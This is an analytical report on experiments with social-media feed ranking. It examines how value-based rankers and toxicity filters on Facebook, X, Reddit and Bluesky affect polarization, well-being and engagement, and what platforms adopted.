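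The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.48 degrees, from an average of about 40. The margin of error just includes zero. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is not what most people hope for when they want less polarization. Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.11 degrees is for warmth towards the other party alone, so the two results are less alike than Stray and colleagues' comparison suggests.

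The team also notes that the American gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 0.6 degrees a year is slow.

The team had registered the pooled test in advance, so it could not choose the most successful ranker afterwards and report only that one. But it had also registered ten primary outcomes, and the paper describes no correction for testing so many. After a strict correction, the fall in reported experience would still be statistically significant, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, would not.

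That second result comes from asking people whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. The team suggests that news is often depressing and that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. It also suggests that these rankers removed posts people valued, but *Add News* didn't remove any posts.

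People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, and the team doesn't know why. The changes amounted to seconds a day, compared with average daily use of roughly six minutes on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Combined time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes (11 seconds) a day, which is not significant at the 5% level. Likes, shares and other actions also rose on X and fell on Facebook.

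Oddly, the published totals for time match the paper's separate figures for the two bridging rankers almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of all five rankers would give a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X and losses of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. One possible reason is that the team gave the control group a start date based on the earliest rankers, which may have left the later three without a matching comparison in this calculation. If so, the published gain of 0.32 minutes on X applies only to the two bridging rankers.

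### Outcomes that did not move

The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. People also became no better at telling real headlines from altered ones, even with *Add News*, a ranker designed to increase knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

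The Challenge also put a question in people's feeds each week, but the answers showed no significant effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, such questions had produced some of the clearest results. The Challenge's low response rate may explain the difference, since each question received only 1,600 to 2,700 answers over the whole experiment.

Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, while the team had hoped for 12,000. People in the control group were about as likely to complete a later survey as people with a new ranking, so dropout probably did not create the effect. It does make it harder to say whom the effect applies to. People who keep a research extension for months for two $5 payments may be unusual, and the team had admitted only people who used a computer for at least 30% of their social media use.

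The sample also leaned left, with 62% Democrats or people close to the party. But polarization fell by about as much among Democrats (0.026 SD) as among everyone else (0.032 SD), which makes the imbalance less of a concern. It is less clear whether the result extends beyond X. When the team left out everyone who had used X before the re-ranking began, the fall shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant. However, this estimate is less precise because the group is smaller, and it is compatible with the full-sample result.

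### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm instead of designing a new one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to stay on whichever feed they were assigned. They randomly assigned active American users to a feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effect of switching an algorithm on, while the Meta studies had measured only the effect of switching one off.

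Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it off had no comparable effect.

The researchers think the difference comes from whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in the chronological feed if they later switched it off.

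This could explain why the Meta studies found no change in political opinions, since most of their participants had presumably used an algorithmic feed for years. But the researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the surveys missed, such as a stronger wish for control, and may therefore have reacted differently.

It also can't explain the Meta studies' results on polarization. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, an index of partisanship and affective polarization barely moved when people switched the algorithm on (−0.004 SD) or off (0.002 SD). Evidently, people's opinions can shift without changing how much they dislike the other side.

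The size of the change in content may be a better explanation. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, attacks on the other side were only somewhat more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine in ten flagged posts but moved people by only two degrees. If hostile posts are what matters, replacing the whole feed may change too few of them to have a measurable effect.

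### Custom feeds on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that its users can adopt, so researchers can control the whole ranking without an extension. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a study published in *Nature*. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", promoted constructive posts and demoted both toxic posts and people who posted more than five times in a day.

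About 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans each used one of these feeds, assigned at random, for eight weeks around the 2024 election. They had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. These rules ensured that people saw the feeds, but they make the study weak evidence of how much people would use each feed by choice.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The third feed reduced toxic posts and moral outrage compared with the engagement feed.

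In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady presents the third feed as a way to make feeds more representative without judging their content, and the article treats the fall in toxic posts as a side effect. But the study's supplement lists a penalty for toxicity as part of the design, and demoting toxic posts naturally leaves fewer of them in the feed. The experiment therefore can't show how much limiting frequent posters would achieve by itself.

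The two accounts also differ on what people on the engagement feed got wrong. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that they underestimated their network's tolerance of such posts. Both report that the engagement feed made people less accurate.

The main survey outcomes measured how people perceived others. Brady and colleagues asked participants about their own dislike of the other party only as an exploratory measure, and neither account gives a result for it. The study is therefore good evidence that ranking changes how people perceive their opponents, on a platform whose users lean left, but it can't confirm or contradict the Challenge's result on polarization.

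### Would a whole platform see more?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* accepts that the experiment's effect was small. It argues that a platform would get a larger one because it could change feeds on phones, people would influence one another, and creators would adapt. The experiment did not test any of these reasons.

The argument about phones is the most straightforward. Participants spent under nine minutes a day on the three platforms in their browsers, and still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones. Re-ranking their phone feeds as well would expose them to the new ranking for much longer. This would probably increase the effect, but nobody knows by how much. Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments suggest that the effect may not grow in proportion to the change in what people see.

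The second reason depends on two steps. People who see fewer hostile posts must share fewer themselves, and this must then make their friends less polarized. Stray and colleagues cite earlier experiments in support of the first step, but the newer field studies add little support. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in what people reposted or how much they wrote, and Brady and colleagues found none in posting, liking or sharing. The Challenge's team collected 1.2 million of its participants' posts and comments but had not analysed their text when it announced the results. Testing the second step would require a different kind of experiment, in which whole groups of friends receive the new ranking together.

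The effect on creators could matter most, because a politician or journalist who changes tone affects everyone who reads them. Some evidence from other settings suggests that creators respond to ranking. They might write more constructively, or learn to put an attack inside a personal story that a classifier scores as bridging. The experiments could not have detected either response, because re-ranking the feeds of a few thousand readers gives creators no reason to change.

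The paper applies this reasoning only to the benefits. If more exposure would reduce polarization further, it might also further worsen users' reported experience, which fell slightly more than polarization did. A company might avoid some of that decline because it would have time to refine a ranker with its users, which the Challenge's team did not have.

The paper also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and possibly compounding. It contrasts them with those of one-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees before the effect wears off. A platform can leave a ranking in place for years, but it is unclear whether people would keep responding to it. The Challenge's estimate combines its two later surveys, so it can't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Gauthier and colleagues' finding about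 followed accounts shows one way effects could accumulate, though so far only for political opinions.

Members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, which will let people use prosocial feeds in their daily lives. It should show whether people want such feeds and keep using them. It will provide less evidence about how the feeds affect polarization unless the team assigns them at random, because people who choose a prosocial feed probably differ from those who don't. Testing the arguments about friends and creators would require changing the ranking for everyone in some places and no one in others, which only the platform can do on the largest networks.

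## Does value-based ranking make users feel better?

The experiments on live feeds mainly measured how people feel about their political opponents. The agenda of 2021 to 2024 also aimed to improve users' own lives, but the results so far are discouraging. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on well-being, and a 2026 experiment found that hiding toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed.

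### How researchers measure well-being

Some researchers use medical screening questionnaires. The GAD-7 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of seven symptoms of anxiety, such as trouble relaxing. The PHQ-8 asks the same about eight symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the maximum total is 21 on the GAD-7 and 24 on the PHQ-8. On both, 10 is the usual threshold for moderate symptoms, but reaching it is not a diagnosis.

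In other studies, people answer questions about their life as a whole, such as whether they agree with the statement "I was satisfied with my life" for the past four weeks.

The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) takes a narrower approach, surveying a nationally representative panel of 1,965 Americans about what happened to them on particular platforms. Its four questions cover the same kinds of experience as the Challenge's survey, such as learning something useful or seeing content that is bad for the world, but refer to the past 28 days. *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* gives their wording.

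X had the highest rate of negative experiences in all five waves of the survey up to December 2024, according to the Neely Center (2024). This doesn't show how X's ranking affects its users, since people who like arguments may choose X. The survey's question about content that is bad for the world doesn't measure users' own well-being. The Challenge's rankers slightly worsened the answers to such questions without detectably changing well-being, so one can change without the other.

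### Why the scores rarely move

Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

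Effects this small are hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD). That is about 700 people per group for a difference of 0.15 SD and 6,400 for 0.05 SD. Researchers can use fewer people if they also survey them beforehand, because they can then compare changes instead of levels.

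Most ranking tests also change only part of what people see, on one or a few platforms, and many other things affect their mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used an index of happiness, depression and anxiety during the 2020 US election. Republicans scored 0.48 SD higher than otherwise similar Democrats, and men scored 0.22 SD higher than women. The election seems to have lowered the control groups' scores by 0.07 to 0.09 SD, which is more than most ranking changes raise or lower such measures.

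A null result can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Videos about dieting, for instance, may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger change, using a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit so that the posts below moved up. This is filtering rather than ranking, but it has much the same effect as a very large penalty on toxicity in the ranking formula. Three of the four authors had also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

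The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33 on Jigsaw's Perspective service, which estimates the share of human raters who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. For half of the people in the filtered group, it also hid posts that Perspective rated as strongly "alienating", such as those that treat opponents as less than human. Half of the control group saw their normal feeds, and the other half had posts hidden at random.

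The study ran once during the 2024 election campaign and again between May and September 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey after six weeks. The filter removed nearly all toxic content, which made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of the filter | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
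| Index of anxiety and depression | +0.15 SD | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| GAD-7 (0 to 21) | +0.7 points | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| PHQ-8 (0 to 24) | +0.9 points | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| At least moderate anxiety or depression | +12.1 percentage points | 5 to 19 |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Anger | −0.03 SD | −0.29 to 0.23 |

Higher scores are worse on every row. About 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms when the study began, so a rise of 12 points is large. But its size depends partly on the threshold the researchers used for moderate symptoms. They left out a ninth question, about suicidal thoughts, for ethical reasons and scaled up the depression score to compensate, so a total of 9 counted as moderate. With the usual threshold of 10, the rise is 9.3 points.

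Random hiding did not have this effect. People who lost random posts had slightly fewer symptoms than those who lost nothing (−0.08 SD), a difference well within the margin of error. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts rather than from gaps in the feed. Expectations are also an unlikely explanation, because people with the filter were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed. The filter group's symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher at twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

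The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The team planned to recruit about 2,578 people but got just over half that number. With the precision it achieved, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more. Significant effects found in studies this small tend to be overestimates. The team's analysis, run exactly as registered, gives 0.12 SD with the same participants and 0.14 SD with everyone who completed the survey.

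The Challenge's null result is consistent with this one, because moving toxic posts down the feed is a far weaker treatment than hiding them. But the two results don't show how much a platform could demote toxic posts before users felt worse.

### Was it loneliness?

Loneliness rose more than any other outcome, and the increase remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed a sense of company along with the hostility. Readers can see from even a rude post that other people are there and what they are arguing about.

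Differences between users also fit this explanation. The estimated harm was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know one another. The estimated harm was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts and fewer from public figures and organisations.

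Politics may also explain some of the harm. The filter harmed Democrats (0.19 SD) and Republicans (0.16 SD), but had little effect on independents (0.03 SD). When a toxic political post clearly favoured one party, that party was usually the reader's own (about four times in five on Facebook and three in four on X). This resembles the Twitter audit, in which people wanted to see attacks on their opponents. But only about 9% of the toxic posts on Facebook were political, so politics can't explain much of the harm to Facebook users.

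The evidence on loneliness is thin. The researchers added questions about it in October 2024, after early results had shown that the filter was making people feel worse. Only the second group of participants answered them both before and after six weeks, which leaves 342 responses from 171 people. A programming mistake also left out the question about feeling isolated, one of three in the standard scale.

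The first group answered the loneliness questions only at twelve weeks, and people with the filter were hardly lonelier than the others (0.07 SD, with a margin of error that easily includes zero). Combining the two groups gives a 0.21 SD rise in loneliness. Even if the filter did make people lonelier, that wouldn't prove loneliness caused the other symptoms, because depression can also make people feel lonely.

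In a partly parallel result, *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) found that after people first encountered a news feed, their posts expressed more depression, anxiety and stress than those of comparable users, but 41% less loneliness. Unpleasant content may therefore help people feel less alone. However, the study analysed what people wrote, and anyone discussing bad news will use gloomy words. It also linked unpleasant content to more signs of distress, whereas in the toxicity experiment removing such content increased distress.

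### Why leaving Facebook can still help

Other experiments paid people to deactivate their accounts, and on average they felt slightly better. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Much larger experiments in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for one week.

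| Experiment | Time away | Improvement in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.041 SD |

The Instagram result was not significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. The 2020 Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If leaving a platform altogether has no larger effect than this, the effects of small changes to a feed will probably be hard to detect.

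Meta also has unpublished evidence from a 2020 study. According to company documents quoted in Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta says it stopped the research because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Neither article gives the size of the effects.

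Leaving a platform changes much more than filtering it does. Someone who leaves loses the company it provides, but also stops seeing other people's holiday photos and gets back the time it took up. In 2018, people who deactivated their accounts gained an hour a day and reported spending more time with friends and family. Someone who uses a filter still spends that time on the app and still sees the holiday photos, and loses only the toxic posts. If those posts provide some company, the filter can make that person feel worse, even though the platform as a whole does slight harm.

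The effect sizes are harder to reconcile. Leaving Facebook also removes its toxic posts. If the effects simply added up, losing those posts would make users feel 0.15 SD worse, so losing everything else would have to make them feel 0.21 SD better to produce the overall improvement of 0.06 SD. That seems a large gain from losing the harmless-looking part of the feed.

One possible explanation is that people who leave a platform know what they have given up and look for a replacement, while people with an invisible filter do not. In 2020, people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. Another possible explanation is that the filter's true effect is well below 0.15 SD. The studies also asked different questions and recruited different people, so the comparison is only rough.

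People's experiences varied more than the averages show. About 80% of those who left Facebook in 2018 said leaving had been good for them, but one participant, who was often alone, "felt very cut off from people that I like".

### Smaller aims and younger users

The better-documented improvements are in particular experiences. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described had found that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it much harder to improve teenagers' general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on broader well-being.

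Even a modest improvement like this depends on the default setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

Piccardi and colleagues found that ranking changes can also improve people's feelings while they scroll, but the effect did not appear in their final survey. A brief improvement in mood has some value, but the agenda's goal was lasting benefit.

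Most of the evidence on young people is about leaving a platform rather than changing its ranking. In the 2020 Instagram experiment, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.11 SD, more than any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the study included no one under 18. The result suggests that Instagram is a sensible place to look for a ranking that helps young women, but it doesn't show which posts to rank differently.

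### What a list of values can miss

The 2022 list puts safety under one heading and "connection" and "community and belonging" under another, but a single post can affect both. An insulting comment from a friend may count against safety yet help the reader feel part of a group. A classifier that reads only the text will miss the second effect.

In the toxicity experiment, a team that judged its work by a toxicity score would have reported near-total success, but users' mental health, which the score was supposed to help protect, got worse. A quality score, like a click, is a proxy for what people value, so designers need separate evidence that improving it helps anyone.

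Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues firmly reject the conclusion that platforms should give up moderation. They measured only the effects on desktop readers over a few weeks. They did not count the benefits to the people attacked in toxic posts, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline.

They suggest hiding less and giving users more choice. A platform could put a warning on a toxic post and let people open it, let users set their own threshold, or treat posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures. They tested none of these, but in Jia and colleagues' experiment, warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech.

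Asking users whether they like the new feed may not catch such a mistake. The people with the filter had more symptoms after six weeks, but they hadn't noticed that their feeds were different. A company would have to measure well-being directly, in a randomised test with thousands of people, to tell whether a change meant to protect users had worked.

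## What does it cost a platform to rank by something other than engagement?

A company that found a ranking that was better for its users would still want to know how much business it would lose by switching. There is good evidence that dropping engagement predictions is costly. Whether adding quality scores to them is also costly, and whether losses in the first few weeks last, depends on the kind of content and on how long the company waits. People who say that platforms can't afford to change usually claim that both changes are costly and that the early losses will last.

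### Feeds without an algorithm

The clearest evidence comes from chronological feeds. In the 2020 Meta study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), some participants got such a feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that they spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) compares participants' time on Facebook with that of the average American user. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Time spent was therefore about 21% lower with the chronological feed (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) gives the fall as 73%, apparently by misreading the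 first of these numbers.

Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several companies at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had run similar experiments, in which the losses persisted for months or years. The losses may also grow over time. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

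The loss in engagement was less clear on X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD, but switching it off lowered the index by only 0.06 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. The index was based on survey answers, so it measures use less precisely than a company's own records would.

Kalra (2024) tested a blunter change in an experiment with millions of users of a TikTok-like platform in India, replacing the algorithm's choices with random content. Exposure to hateful posts fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. If the number of posts people saw fell as much as their use did, the drop in use explains the whole drop in exposure, and the hateful share of what they saw rose by about 12% (0.73 ÷ 0.65 = 1.12).

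Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found the same pattern on Twitter. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, they report that people with the algorithmic feed saw a slightly lower rate of abusive posts but more of them in total, because they saw more posts overall.

These experiments removed both the engagement predictions and the quality scores that Facebook and Instagram ordinarily use to rank their feeds. Without the quality scores, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% on Facebook and 22% on Instagram. Uncivil posts fell by 43% on Facebook. Some people may have left because the feed got worse in ways unrelated to engagement. Most proposals for ranking by values would change the feed much less, because they would keep the engagement predictions and add something to them.

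### Adding quality scores

Many participants at the workshop had found that engaging posts tend to score lower on quality, especially posts about politics or health. Giving quality more weight therefore usually reduces engagement somewhat at first. But participants generally believed that ranking by many kinds of quality score brings more people back in the long run, and two experiments support this belief.

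Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important were the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. A company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity.

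YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change.

Both results are partly second-hand. The two-year Facebook result and the YouTube figures come from books, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how large the eventual gains were. Companies may also be more willing to discuss short-term losses that led to later gains than losses that didn't. Still, the Facebook case is hard to dismiss as publicity, because its first-month figures come from a leaked internal document.

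### What a two-week test misses

Reversals like these seem to be unusual. At a second workshop, with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most participants thought short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026). In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision staff would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

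But participants named three cases in which reversals are more common: changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some tests of prices. The first covers much of what the agenda of 2021 to 2024 asked companies to do. The Netflix comparison also stops at two months, and some reversals take longer. When Facebook began sending people only the notifications it considered relevant, their time on the platform fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year.

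A reversal can happen because people click less as soon as a ranking change removes clickbait, but learn only gradually that the feed has become more worth opening. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

For example, suppose that demoting trashy videos cuts watch time by 1% at once, and that people who come back more often eventually add 1.3%. If half of the remaining gain arrives every 30 days, then after t days:

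change in watch time (%) = −1 + 1.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

| Time since the change | Change in watch time |
|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.8% |
| 2 weeks | −0.6% |
| 3 weeks | −0.5% |
| 3 months | +0.1% |
| Eventually | +0.3% |

These invented numbers roughly match YouTube's result. The change breaks even after about nine weeks, so a company that decides after one or two weeks will reject it. Short tests also include too many of the most active users and may miss people who rarely visit, whom a better feed might win back.

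Companies can try to predict the long-run effect from short-run measures, but Sigerson and colleagues report that such predictions work well only for changes similar to those they were learned from. Predictions based on ordinary usage data can even get the direction of the effect wrong, as some did when researchers checked them against a 21-month test of advertising at the music service Pandora.

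Past experiments are a better guide, but few companies have run enough long ones. Teams also tend to stop tests that start very badly, so their records will contain few examples of early losses that later reversed. A company could go on believing that early losses last because it never runs these tests long enough to check.

### Posts that people dislike but stay for

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as spam and misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks. Both attract engagement, but he argues that low-quality content drives people away in the long run, while sensitive content typically keeps them coming back. If he is right, a company that demotes hostile posts shouldn't expect to regain the engagement it loses, as it might after demoting clickbait.

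Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured what platforms lose in the short run when toxic content is hidden. In summer 2022, before the mental health experiment, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded two weeks of normal use. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants without telling them, using a toxicity score of 0.3 as the threshold. It hid 7% of what those users would have seen, and the average toxicity of their feeds fell by 73%.

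| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Engagement index, all three platforms | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other sites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% on Facebook, −25% on Twitter |

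The experiment had no group with posts removed at random, so some of the fall might have come from removing any posts the platform had picked for their appeal. The researchers point out, though, that people's time on Facebook didn't fall when Meta showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources. In a separate survey experiment the researchers ran with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Toxicity therefore seems to attract engagement directly, apparently by making people curious.

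Curiosity is a poor guide to what people gain from a post. The researchers asked people how much money they would want to read similar posts later. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference.

Six weeks is too short to rule out a later recovery. If the effect on daily users has a half-life of one month, only about 60% of it would have appeared by then. But if Cunningham is right about sensitive content, the rest would be a further loss of daily users.

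The extra time on other sites went mainly to other social media. People with chronological feeds in the Meta study also spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer. A platform that changes its ranking alone sends some of its users to rivals that haven't changed theirs. It would probably lose less if they all changed together, but no experiment has tested this.

Lost user time is only part of the effect on a platform's business. Cunningham notes that sensitive content brings trouble from advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press, so removing it has some commercial value. Advertisers' objections may not last, though. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the price of a thousand advertising views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk bought the company, but rose to $2.23 by 2024.

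### Are platforms on the Pareto frontier?

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a "Pareto frontier". A ranking is on the frontier if no available alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. Suppose a company can choose among four rankings:

| Ranking | Minutes per user per day | Users who call the feed good for society |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40% |
| B | 29 | 55% |
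| C | 25 | 65% |
| D | 27 | 45% |

A, B and C are on the frontier, but D is not, because B does better on both measures. A company can gain two minutes as well as goodwill by switching from D to B, but it has to give up a minute to switch from A to B.

A company at D that tested only C would lose two minutes and, not having tried B, might conclude that serving society costs money. One experiment that loses minutes therefore can't show that a platform is on the frontier, but one change that improves both measures shows that it was not.

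By this test, YouTube was off the frontier before it demoted tabloid-style videos, if we accept that society benefits from fewer of them. Facebook would have been off it without its terms against clickbait. But both companies found these improvements years ago, so they are weak evidence that similar ones remain.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a week-long campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations people received. Their total use rose by about 2%, which suggests that the platform had not been getting as much use as it could. But use at night rose by nearly 15%, which is not clearly good for society. Meta's survey models raised both engagement and survey ratings, though the ratings concerned viewers' own interests.

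The Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly increased time spent on X and reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is at the point where doing more good for society would hurt its business. That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't show that X could do more good without hurting its business. The experiment changed participants' feeds on all three platforms at once, so the small fall in polarization can't be attributed to the changes on X alone.

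Even a platform on the frontier may be able to improve its feed while losing little engagement. Small changes to the ranking barely reduce engagement when it is at its maximum, because the curve is nearly flat there, like the top of a rounded hill. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) estimated the frontier for 39,817 YouTube videos, using a measure of quality based on how conspiratorial each video seemed. Starting from maximum engagement, a 0.1% loss of engagement brought a 1.1% gain in average quality.

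Near a smooth maximum, the platform's loss grows with roughly the square of the gain, so doubling the gain to 2.2% would quadruple the loss to about 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the 2020 estimate is probably optimistic, because they tested their predictions on the same data they had used to train them.

The evidence is consistent with platforms having already made the easiest improvements but judging new ones too early. Some quality improvements would probably still pay for themselves if companies waited several months. Hiding toxic posts looks more like a net loss, at least for a platform that does it alone.

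None of these experiments measures how creators would respond to a new ranking. In the theoretical model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators can invest either in quality or in tricks that attract clicks. Once they adapt, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

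## What did companies adopt, and what did they drop?

Companies were using some of the agenda's methods before anyone wrote the agenda down, and they have since dropped others. Their announcements don't reliably show which methods they use or have dropped, because a company can announce a goal and leave its ranking formula as it was, and it can also change the formula without telling the public.

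### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) reported that the feed would favour what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands. That April, Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, described the aim as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*).

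The change was meant to improve well-being. In their 2021 review, Stray and colleagues called the new measure an explicit proxy for well-being and noted that Facebook had published nothing about the outcome. Leaked documents later revealed some of the results. One was the survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being. Another, from 2019, reported results that were barely significant or not significant, according to Cunningham and colleagues, on whether people were satisfied with their feed, whether they found it relevant, and whether it showed them the people who mattered to them, which the change was designed to do.

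The new formula gave more weight to predicted comments, reactions and shares. Both friendly conversations and angry arguments produce comments. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because the new ranking rewarded it. Zuckerberg had already written in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

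Facebook kept the measure anyway. In its public description of the feed, as of March 2026, Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models. One of those it uses most often predicts whether someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which can now include "spending time viewing it". That is close to the solitary consumption Mosseri wanted less of. Meta also lists a prediction of whether someone will find a post worth their time, but among those it uses less often. One unusual model predicts whether a user's response to a page's post will encourage the page to share more that the user would value.

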